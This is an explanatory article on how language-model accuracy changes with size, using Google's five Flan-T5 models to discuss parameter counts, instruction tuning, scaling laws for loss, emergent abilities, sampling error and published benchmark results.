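# How accuracy grows with model size: Flan-T5, open-weight families and proprietary models

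## What the Flan-T5 models are and how their accuracy is measured

Flan-T5 is a family of five language models that Google released in late 2022, ranging from about 80 million to about 11 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts to bring the model's outputs close to the wanted ones, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Larger models tend to answer more test questions correctly, but it is hard to tell how many more, or whether the gain shrinks as models grow, by comparing unrelated models, because they also differ in training text and design. Google built the five Flan-T5 models in much the same way and published their weights, so anyone can give all five the same test and attribute most of the difference in accuracy to size.

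In 2026 Flan-T5 is old and far behind current models, and people use it mainly for controlled comparisons and as a base for small fine-tuned systems. In mid-2026 *Model Card for FLAN-T5 large* on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, showed about 482,000 downloads in a month and 212 fine-tuned descendants. *Model Card for FLAN-T5 XXL*, which covers the largest size, showed about 11,500 downloads.

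### Encoder and decoder

The Flan-T5 family descends from T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5 as a model that handles every task by taking text as input and producing text as output. T5 is a transformer, a network of stacked layers that processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, a mechanism called attention recomputes each token's representation as a weighted average over other tokens.

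T5 has two such stacks. The encoder reads the input, and each input token can draw on both earlier and later tokens. The decoder then writes the answer one token at a time, drawing on the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written. A decoder-only model, the design of the GPT series, uses a single stack to read the input and write the answer. It treats question and answer as one continuous text, and each token can draw only on earlier tokens, even inside the question. Raffel and colleagues regard this as an unnecessary limit. For example, in their test sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a decoder-only model has to form its representation of "they" without "feared violence", the words that show who "they" are.

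The two designs also differ in how much computation they need per parameter. A model with a 12-layer encoder and a 12-layer decoder has about as many parameters as a 24-layer decoder-only model, but needs only about as much computation as a 12-layer one, because the input passes only through the encoder and the output only through the decoder. Flan-T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, therefore needs roughly as much computation as a decoder-only model half its size. A comparison of the two designs at "equal size" can match either parameters or computation, but not both.

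Raffel and colleagues first trained T5 to fill gaps in text. They removed 15% of the tokens from C4, their corpus of about 750 gigabytes of cleaned English web text, and trained the model to supply them. For example, they would cut "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" and leave a numbered marker in each gap. Flan-T5 starts from a revised version, T5 1.1. According to Google Research's *Models*, the documentation page for the released weights, Google trained T5 1.1 for another 100,000 steps to continue text and then instruction-tuned it.

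### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can follow new instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten instruction templates for each of over 60 existing datasets. A translation dataset, for instance, pairs "The dog runs." with "Le chien court." without stating the task. A template changes the input to "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" and leaves the target the same. Some templates reverse the task, so the model writes a film review instead of labelling one as positive or negative.

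The instructions themselves contribute to the benefit of instruction tuning. When Wei and colleagues tuned the same model on the same data without instructions, it did substantially worse on types of task it had not been trained on. Instruction tuning improved their models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on such tasks, but made those of 8 billion and below worse. The researchers suggested that learning some 40 tasks used up a small model's whole capacity.

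Flan-T5 does not fit that pattern. All but one of its sizes are below 8 billion parameters, and Google Research reports that the tuned models significantly outperform the models they started from. Google used a much larger collection of tasks (1,836) and also started from different models, so it is unclear which change removed the penalty.

### Five sizes, several counts

*Transformer models* (Amatriain, Sankar and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual parameter counts for the Flan-T5 models: 80 million, 250 million, 780 million, 3 billion and 11 billion. The table shows these alongside the full counts and the figures for the corresponding original T5 models.

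| Flan-T5 model | Usual figure | Full count | Original T5 | Layers in each stack | Width | Instruction-tuning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80M | 77.0M | 60M | 8 | 512 | 98,000 |
| Base | 250M | 247.6M | 220M | 12 | 768 | 84,000 |
| Large | 780M | 783.2M | 770M | 24 | 1,024 | 64,000 |
| XL | 3B | 2.85B | 2.8B | 24 | 2,048 | 38,000 |
| XXL | 11B | 11.1B | 11B | 24 | 4,096 | 14,000 |

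(Width is how many numbers represent each token as it passes between layers.)

Papers on Flan-T5 often give T5's parameter counts instead of Flan-T5's. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) lists Flan-T5 Small at 60 million parameters, and *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Base at 220 million and Large at 770 million. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) lists the same three models at 77, 250 and 800 million.

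Most of the gap comes from the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each of the roughly 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. *Who Needs Decoders?* (Fathullah, Radmard and colleagues, 2023) breaks down the original T5's parameter count by component. In Small, the embeddings take 16.4 million parameters, and the model uses the same table to read input tokens and to choose output tokens. Counting that table once gives a total of 60.5 million. T5 1.1 has a separate output table, which adds another 16.4 million and brings the total to 77 million. In Base, the second table adds 24.7 million, raising the total from 222.9 million to 247.6 million. For the original Large, Fathullah and colleagues get 737.7 million, and the familiar figure of 770 million results only from counting the shared table twice.

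Whether embeddings are counted matters mainly for the smaller models, because the two embedding tables hold 43% of Flan-T5 Small's parameters but only about 2% of XXL's. Base is 3.2 times the size of Small with embeddings and 4.5 times without them. Leaving them out therefore lowers the measured accuracy gain per tenfold increase in parameters by about a fifth between Small and Base, but hardly changes it between XL and XXL. As a result, a curve that flattens as models grow will flatten slightly less if embeddings are excluded.

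### What the shared recipe holds fixed

The five models share their web text, vocabulary, gap-filling objective and collection of instruction tasks. Google trained T5 1.1 on web text alone, which in one respect makes its sizes easier to compare than those of the original T5. Raffel and colleagues had mixed supervised tasks into the first phase of the original's training and changed the proportions with model size.

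Training compute still varies greatly between sizes. Raffel and colleagues trained every size of the original T5 for a million steps, on about a trillion tokens, and the T5 1.1 models also ran for a million steps each. Since the computation per token rises with the parameter count, XXL took about 145 times as much compute as Small. Comparing the sizes therefore shows the effect of raising size and compute together over a fixed amount of text. In one experiment, Raffel and colleagues started from a model of 220 million parameters that averaged 71.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, and tested different ways to use four times the compute. Training the same model four times as long raised the score to 74.7, and training a model four times the size for the original number of steps raised it to 78.0. On that benchmark, longer training alone gave about half the gain of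 using a larger model.

The models also get both deeper and wider from Small to Large, but Large, XL and XXL all have 24 layers in each stack and differ mainly in width. If accuracy grows more slowly above Large, this change in shape is one possible reason.

The last column of the table gives the number of tuning steps, which follows from the step numbers in the names of the released files. XXL was tuned for about a seventh as many steps as Small. Each step on XXL takes far more compute, so XXL probably still used more compute in this phase, but it may have been tuned on fewer examples.

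Flan-UL2 is a related model with 20 billion parameters. It has broadly the same architecture as the Flan-T5 models and also went through Flan instruction tuning, but its pretraining used a different objective, a mixture of several kinds of gap-filling. If Flan-UL2 scores higher than XXL, the cause could be its size or its objective, so adding it to the curve as a sixth point would mix the two effects.

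### Scores and chance levels

Accuracy is the share of test questions a model gets right. Flan-T5 answers in free text, so scoring it requires a rule for what counts as an answer. Raffel and colleagues marked any output outside the permitted labels as wrong. Another common method ignores the text and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each permitted label. Wei and colleagues note that a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", leaving little for the word itself, so they listed the options in the prompt.

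Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much more common than the others. If 90 of 100 messages are harmless, a model that always answers "harmless" is 90% accurate but misses all 10 of the others. Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving every class equal weight. For each class, precision *P* is the share of cases given that label that belong to the class, and recall *R* is the share of cases in the class that the model labels correctly. The class's F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the average F1 over all classes. The always-harmless model has an F1 of 0.95 on the harmless class and 0 on the other class, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

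Either score should be compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing, for example 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test and 25% on a test with four options. A small model's score of 27% on a four-option test is therefore almost no evidence of ability. If accuracy stays near chance across several model sizes, that means only that the test is too hard for models of those sizes.

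### Prompts and benchmarks

A zero-shot test gives the model an instruction and a question. A few-shot test adds a few worked examples before these. Switching between the two settings can change the score as much as switching models. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports that Flan-T5 XL scored 26.2 zero-shot and 39.3 few-shot on one benchmark. A comparison of model sizes therefore has to use the same setting throughout.

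It also matters whether the task was used in instruction tuning. Held-in tasks were used (though the test questions themselves are separate), and held-out tasks were not. Researchers define "held-out" differently. Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if no dataset of the same type appeared in tuning, so they trained a separate model for each type they tested. Longpre and colleagues required only that the benchmark itself be absent. Flan-T5 had therefore been tuned on plenty of other question-answering data before it was tested on a held-out question-answering benchmark.

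Two held-out benchmarks come up again and again:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects in the sciences, humanities, business, health and other fields. Its questions have four options, so chance is 25%.
- BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks from a larger collection, BIG-Bench, on which Google's PaLM model had scored below human raters. The answer formats differ, so the chance level varies from task to task.

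### When a curve flattens

Flattening means that a tenfold increase in parameters adds fewer points of accuracy than it did at smaller sizes, and that the difference is larger than sampling error would explain. Gains are compared per tenfold increase because the models in a family are not evenly spaced in size. This figure is the gain in points between two models divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their sizes.

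After fine-tuning, the five sizes of the original T5 averaged 63.3, 76.2, 82.3, 86.4 and 88.9 on SuperGLUE. Each larger model scored higher, but the gain per tenfold increase in size fell from about 23 points to 11, then 7, then 4. A curve can therefore flatten while accuracy is still rising.

Sampling error depends on the number of questions. For accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is 1.4 points at 70% accuracy on a thousand questions, and 4 points at 90% on 56 questions, the size of the validation set for CB, one of the SuperGLUE tasks. Scores also vary between training runs. When Raffel and colleagues trained their 220-million-parameter model ten times from scratch, the standard deviation was 3.2 points on CB and 0.4 on the SuperGLUE average. The fall from 23 points to 11 is too large for noise to explain, but the last fall, from 7 to 4, is close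 to what noise could produce.

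## Why accuracy can flatten while a model still improves

On SuperGLUE, the original T5 gained about 23 points per tenfold increase in size between its two smallest models, and about 4 between its two largest. Training lowers a model's loss, the error of its token predictions, and raises test scores only indirectly. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, and researchers report the average over a large body of text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1 to about 37%. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, but accuracy follows it only loosely, because accuracy also depends on how hard the test is, how it is scored and how many questions it has.

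### The power law for loss

With the amount of training text fixed, a power law describes how loss depends on size:

*L*(*N*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α

Here *L* is the loss and *N* is the number of parameters. *E* is the loss that even an infinitely large model would have, because text can't be predicted perfectly. *A* sets the scale of the part that depends on size, and the exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks as *N* grows.

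The best-known values come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), which fitted the law to more than 400 training runs and used the results to design the Chinchilla model. The paper found *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The full law also has a term for the number of training tokens. For a fixed amount of training text, this term is constant (about 0.18 at the roughly one trillion tokens T5 was trained on), so it can be added to *E*. At α = 0.34, a tenfold increase in parameters removes a little over half of the size term, and the next tenfold increase removes a little over half of what is left. The table applies this to the Flan-T5 sizes.

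| Flan-T5 model | Parameters | Size term *A*/*N*^α | Fall from the size below | Fall per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80M | 0.84 | – | – |
| Base | 250M | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Large | 780M | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| XL | 3B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| XXL | 11B | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

(Falls are calculated before rounding.)

Each step multiplies the size by three to four, but the last step lowers the loss only a third as much as the first. If accuracy rose in proportion to the fall in loss, its gain per tenfold increase in size would shrink to under a third of its starting value, even on a test where no model came close to a perfect score. On SuperGLUE, T5's gain shrank to under a fifth. The power law could explain much of that flattening, but probably not all of it.

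These are not Flan-T5's actual losses, because the Chinchilla runs used decoder-only models that predict every next token, whereas T5 learned to fill gaps. Researchers have since fitted separate exponents for encoder-decoder models. The original Chinchilla fit was also wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from their positions and colours in a published chart, refitted the law and obtained *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482 and α = 0.348. The early stop had also made the reported confidence intervals so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The correction changes *E* and the training-data term but barely affects the size term, which becomes 0.86, 0.58, 0.39, 0.24 and 0.16 at the five sizes.

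How researchers count parameters can matter more. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the sizes of the Chinchilla models from their published dimensions. Some differed from the reported sizes by up to 15.2%, yet the fitted law barely changed. But when they added the same constant to every model's count, the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 as the constant increased from about −40 million to +40 million. Including or leaving out embeddings has a similar effect, so an exponent from a study that left them out should not be combined with the counts in the table. Hoffmann and colleagues included them.

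All five Flan-T5 sizes lie within the range of the Chinchilla runs. Beyond that range, the law's predictions are much less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found other curves that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard one. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest training compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but predicts worse the further it is extended.

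### From loss to accuracy

On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing scores about chance and no model can score above 100%, so the link between loss and accuracy has to level off at both ends. The usual choice is the S-shaped logistic curve:

accuracy = *c* + (*u* − *c*)/(1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *m*)))

Here *c* is the chance level, *u* is the ceiling, *m* is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and *k* sets how steep the curve is in the middle.

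The next table applies this curve to three invented tests with four options per question, using the size term from the previous table in place of the loss. In all three, chance is 25%, the ceiling is 95% and *k* is 12. The tests differ only in *m*, which is 0.80 for the easy test, 0.45 for the medium one and 0.15 for the hard one.

| Flan-T5 model | Size term | Easy test (invented) | Medium test (invented) | Hard test (invented) |
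|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.84 | 52% | 26% | 25% |
| Base | 0.57 | 91% | 38% | 25% |
| Large | 0.39 | 94% | 72% | 29% |
| XL | 0.24 | 95% | 90% | 43% |
| XXL | 0.16 | 95% | 93% | 58% |

The same five models would lead to a different conclusion on each of the three tests. On the easy test, size seems to stop mattering after Base. On the hard test, it seems not to matter until Large, and then accuracy doubles. On the medium test, XXL beats XL by only 3 points, although XXL's size term is a third lower. A flat stretch on one test is therefore weak evidence about whether the larger model is better in general, and a harder test may separate the two models clearly.

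Real models show much the same pattern. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets at regular points during training. On eight of these, including TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a scene), scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark and two sets of maths word problems), all three models stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

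Models with equal loss had about the same score, whatever their size. This also held for 28 more models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on different amounts of text. In that experiment, size helped only by lowering the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later work in which models with equal loss still scored about the same when they had different architectures or even different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), as long as the training data was the same.

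In *Scale Efficiently* (2021), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained and fine-tuned over 200 models with T5's architecture, from 5 million to 30 billion parameters. Pretraining loss depended on size and hardly at all on shape, but SuperGLUE scores after fine-tuning depended heavily on both. For example, a version of XXL cut to 12 layers per stack had a better pretraining loss than a version of XL with 32 layers, but scored 76.5 on SuperGLUE against the XL version's 79.9. Tay and colleagues accept that a very large model will beat a tiny one whatever its shape, and their warning is about models of similar size. It matters for Flan-T5, whose shape changes above Large, because an effect of shape on accuracy would not show up in the loss.

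The S-curve also fits some tasks much better than others. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) used models to predict people's survey answers and their choices in psychology experiments. An S-curve relating loss to accuracy explained more than 40% of the variation in accuracy for 16 of 17 world regions, but for only 15 of 24 experiments. The 40% threshold is modest, and the researchers had already adjusted their tasks and prompts to make loss predict accuracy.

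### Wrong answer keys

The invented tests have a ceiling of 95% because real answer keys contain mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have the wrong option marked as correct. A model that knows every answer then scores 95%, and a model can only do better by reproducing the errors. Label errors therefore compress the top of the curve, but random guessing still scores 25% because a guess is as likely to match a wrong answer in the key as a right one.

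Wrong answer keys hide much of the improvement near the ceiling. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, one model answers 98% of the questions correctly, a larger one answers 99% correctly, and neither ever matches a wrong key. The larger model makes half as many real mistakes, but the measured scores are 93.1% and about 94.1%, so measured errors fall by only about a seventh.

### Metrics and sudden jumps

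Accuracy also stays the same when a model improves without changing which answers it picks. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 45%, and a larger model gives them 40% and 42%. The larger model is closer to the right answer, but both are marked wrong. Once the right option is ahead, further gains don't raise accuracy either, so a model that gives it 99% scores no better than one that gives it 60%.

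The same effect can produce sudden jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that extending the trend of the smaller models could not predict such abilities. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule.

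If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets a five-token answer entirely right with probability *p*^5. If *p* rises evenly through 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% as models grow, the share of perfect answers goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, which looks like a late takeoff. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

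Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether the choice of metric can hide steady improvement, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when scored on whether the whole answer was right, but the same outputs showed smooth improvement when scored by how many tokens needed correcting. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original measure. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the abilities that an earlier annotator had marked as emergent appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image models by choosing a metric with a sharp cut-off. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends the argument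 to models that always output their most probable token, and derives S-shaped accuracy curves from a smooth power law for single tokens.

In one of several replies, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU by the probability the model gave to the correct option. This continuous measure, like accuracy, started to rise only once the loss fell below about 2.2. A second continuous measure, the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), improved somewhat before that point. Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always mean a model has become better at the task, so the two sides disagree partly about what counts as progress.

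*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve. Changing the metric would not remove this minimum, but it is unclear how many ordinary benchmark questions resemble the problem.

More direct evidence comes from tracking models during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models of 14 to 410 million parameters, training each size ten times from different random starting weights. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next. All ten models learned the repetition task at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million, but some smaller models never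 did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. When the researchers copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it, they recovered most of the gain, so these jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

Both sides can be right, because a single model may learn a single skill abruptly while a score averaged over many questions or many training runs rises gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metrics explain some reported cases of emergence but not all. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves did not rule out real emergent abilities. Chance in training is a particular problem for Flan-T5, since Google released only one instruction-tuned model of each size. If XL passes a narrow test that Large fails, another training run of Large might have passed it.

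### Sampling error

A plateau may also be just noise. At 50% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error of one model's score is about 2.2 points. If two models take separate tests of that length, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.2 points. If the bigger model scores 2 points higher, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −4 to +8 points, so accuracy could have fallen slightly or risen substantially. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point would take about 5,000 questions per test.

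Showing that a curve has flattened is harder still, because it means comparing two gains. Suppose three models are evenly spaced in size on a logarithmic scale, each is tested on a separate sample of 500 questions, and all score near 50%. The difference between the two gains then has a standard error of about 5.5 points. If the first gain were 10 points and the second 2, the chart would appear to show a plateau, even though the 8-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors.

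Researchers usually give every model the same questions, which allows a paired comparison. Some samples of questions are harder than others, but this affects both models similarly and largely cancels out when their answers are compared question by question. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, 35 are answered correctly only by the larger model and 25 only by the smaller one. The difference is 10 questions, or 2 points, and its standard error is √(60 − 10²/500)/500, or about 1.5 points. This is half the unpaired figure, but a 2-point difference would still be weak evidence. Pairing helps more when the two models agree more often. However, it requires each model's result on every question, and many papers publish only totals. It also doesn't account for variation between training runs.

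Small test sets can hide improvement when accuracy is very low. A model that gets one answer in a thousand completely right will most likely score zero on 100 questions, and so will a model ten times worse. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo identify this as a second source of apparent jumps, after the choice of metric.

### How often accuracy follows a smooth law

How often accuracy can be predicted from loss is an open question. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined how scores changed with loss on 46 tasks from an earlier study. The scores lay close to a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 tasks (39%). On each of the other 28, scores either fell as loss improved, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

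The 39% figure is the share of tasks on which a line through the weaker models' scores would have predicted those of the stronger models. It is not the share on which better models score higher, because a task where scores start flat and rise late counts as a failure.

The same task can also show different trends in different studies. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss, but the trend appeared with a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues note that their evidence comes from only two earlier projects, and that better methods may make forecasts of these trends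 more reliable.

Some newer methods predict accuracy better, but they need more detailed measurements of loss. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports a close fit on all 14 benchmarks tried, using the loss on more than 200 separate sets of text instead of one overall figure. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) keeps information about the loss on individual tokens and trains a small neural network to predict accuracy from it, on the grounds that one average loss and one logistic curve are too rigid to describe every task.

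van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, worked on the flat start of the curve, where small models score near zero and leave no trend to extend. They made each benchmark easier in steps, for instance by putting a worked solution in the prompt with some of its words hidden. They then fitted one S-curve to model size (or training compute) and the amount of help together, and read off the prediction for no help. Across several model families and three hard benchmarks, this cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. Their main comparisons used families in which some models scored zero and others did not, so the ordinary method was at its weakest.

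The hints also revealed differences between models that did not show up in the original test. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, one family's accuracy stayed near zero until training compute reached about 10^22 arithmetic operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones, so the models were improving even where accuracy on the original test was flat.

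## The Flan-T5 developers' experiments across five sizes

Chung and colleagues introduced Flan-T5 in 2022, and other teams at Google soon tested the same five sizes in more detail. In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023), Zhou, Du and colleagues tuned their own copies of all five models on the same 1,836 tasks. They needed these as a baseline for a different kind of model, but the scores are useful in themselves.

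| Flan-T5 model | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | Question answering | MMLU before instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 28.7 | 29.1 | 15.0 | 40.9 | 26.7 |
| Base | 35.6 | 30.3 | 16.4 | 48.8 | 25.7 |
| Large | 44.7 | 34.7 | 22.2 | 64.6 | 25.1 |
| XL | 50.3 | 40.2 | 33.9 | 74.1 | 25.3 |
| XXL | 52.6 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 80.4 | 26.1 |

MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard are held-out, few-shot benchmarks. The reasoning score averages three sets of maths word problems and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering these problems and questions. The question-answering score averages four zero-shot tests. The tests in both averages are held-in. The next table converts the scores into points gained per tenfold increase in parameters.

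| Step | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to Base | 14 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Base to Large | 18 | 9 | 12 | 32 |
| Large to XL | 10 | 9 | 20 | 16 |
| XL to XXL | 4 | 10 | 22 | 11 |

The same five models flatten on MMLU and question answering, but not on BIG-Bench Hard or reasoning.

### Where the gains shrink

The appendix to *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2024) breaks these averages down by task. In question answering, some of the flattening occurs because the larger models are already close to the maximum score on some tests. On BoolQ, the five models scored 63.7, 76.2, 84.0, 88.0 and 89.3. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, XL scored 88.4 and XXL 94.2, a gain of less than 6 points that halved the errors.

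MMLU is different, because 52.6 is far below its ceiling. Google also tuned three sizes of PaLM, its larger decoder-only model, on the Flan tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' results, Flan-PaLM scored 49.3 at 8 billion parameters, 59.6 at 62 billion and 73.5 at 540 billion. Its gain per tenfold increase in parameters rose from about 12 points over the first step to about 15 over the second. Flan-T5's slowdown on MMLU therefore comes from something about the T5 models, such as their pretraining or their shape, rather than from a ceiling on the test.

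The slowdown is also less certain than it looks in the table. Zhou and colleagues used MMLU's small validation set and gave all 57 subjects equal weight, though some have very few questions. A score of 12.5 in college chemistry is one right answer out of eight. By a rough calculation from the subject scores, the standard error of a model's average is about 1.5 points. XXL's 2.3-point lead over XL is therefore weak evidence of any improvement, and the fall from 10 points per tenfold increase in size to 4 is smaller than its own standard error. In world religions, XL answered 14 of the 19 questions correctly and XXL only 6. Without that one subject, XXL's lead would be about 3 points.

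The flattening is clearer over a wider range. MMLU accuracy rose by 16 points per tenfold increase in model size from Small to Large, and by 7 points from Large to XXL. The difference between these two rates is more than two and a half standard errors, even without the extra precision of a paired comparison.

The steady gains on BIG-Bench Hard came from some tasks much more than others. On questions about dates, the score rose from 24.4 at Large to 46.8 at XL and 69.6 at XXL. On puzzles that require putting three objects in order, it rose with each increase in size, from 30.8 to 76.0. Scores on other tasks barely changed. When the model had to track three objects as people swapped them, all five sizes scored between 28.8 and 33.6, where chance is 33. On multistep arithmetic, no size scored above 0.4.

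Those flat results depend partly on how the researchers asked the questions. Flan-PaLM 540B also scored at chance (32.4) on the swapping task when it had to answer at once, but it scored 71.6 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Flan-T5 XXL scored only 24.8 with written reasoning. Written reasoning lowered the MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard averages at every Flan-T5 size, but it raised Flan-PaLM 540B's BIG-Bench Hard average from 57.9 to 66.3. A size comparison that allows only immediate answers can therefore miss abilities that appear in larger models.

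On the GSM8K maths problems, the five sizes scored 2.1, 3.9, 8.6, 16.9 and 26.7, from smallest to largest. The gains grew with each step, as in the early part of an S-curve. The link between loss and accuracy would predict this pattern while scores are still far below the maximum. These results don't show that T5 would keep improving at this rate beyond 11 billion parameters.

### More tuning tasks help larger models more

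T5's SuperGLUE scores after fine-tuning had already shown that the larger models were better, but before instruction tuning they could not use that advantage when prompted with exam questions. All five untuned models scored at chance on MMLU, so their scores did not reflect the difference. Instruction tuning raised Zhou and colleagues' combined score for the four test groups by 2.4 points at Small, 7.7 at Base, 16.3 at Large, 22.1 at XL and 24.0 at XXL.

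Longpre and colleagues varied both model size and the number of tuning tasks. They tuned each of the five sizes on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full collection of about 1,800. Every subset included the same eight held-in tasks, four of question answering and four of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The smallest subset therefore contained only these eight, and the larger ones show how learning other tasks affects performance on them.

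Held-in scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined. Larger models peaked later and lost less. Longpre and colleagues treat the decline as a sign of limited capacity, but adding tasks also reduces the held-in tasks' share of the training, which could lower the scores too.

Held-out MMLU scores rose log-linearly with the number of tuning tasks, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. Small peaked before the full collection, while the other four sizes did best with all the tasks. Longpre and colleagues published these curves as a chart without a table of values, but their description is enough to show that the measured benefit of size depends on the tuning data, because the gap between Small and the larger models widens as the collection grows.

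The Flan-T5 developers concluded that even the Base model may not have used up its capacity, and that the largest models could benefit from thousands more tasks. They also warned against simply adding tasks, because their experiment counted all tasks equally, while some sources help much more than others.

A similar experiment with a larger model fits this pattern. In *OPT-IML* (2022), Iyer, Lin and colleagues at Meta tuned a decoder-only model of 30 billion parameters on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks. Scores on new tasks rose with the number of tuning tasks, while scores on tasks included in every subset stayed about the same. However, the model differs from T5 in much more than size.

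### The effect of tuning data at a fixed size

Longpre and colleagues also held size constant and changed the data. They tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on four public collections of instruction tasks.

| Tuning collection | MMLU zero-shot | MMLU few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions | 35.6 | 31.1 | 15.6 |
| Flan 2021 | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.3 |
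| P3++ | 46.1 | 34.1 | 30.8 |
| Flan 2022 (used for Flan-T5) | 50.3 | 52.4 | 39.3 |

Zero-shot MMLU scores varied by almost 15 points depending on the collection, and few-shot scores by 21. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, few-shot MMLU rose by 22 points from Small to XL, which has 37 times as many parameters. The choice of data can therefore matter as much as a very large difference in size. However, much of the zero-shot range is due to the worst collection, and P3++ came within about 4 points of Flan 2022.

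Part of Flan 2022's advantage comes from how its developers prepared the tasks. One technique, input inversion, reverses a task so that the model receives an answer and writes the question. Leaving out input inversion lowered zero-shot MMLU from 50.3 to 41.7 but left the held-in score unchanged at 73.8. Leaving out prompts with worked examples lowered few-shot MMLU from 52.4 to 38.7. In a separate test, removing any one of the six sources of tasks lowered MMLU by at most 2.6 points.

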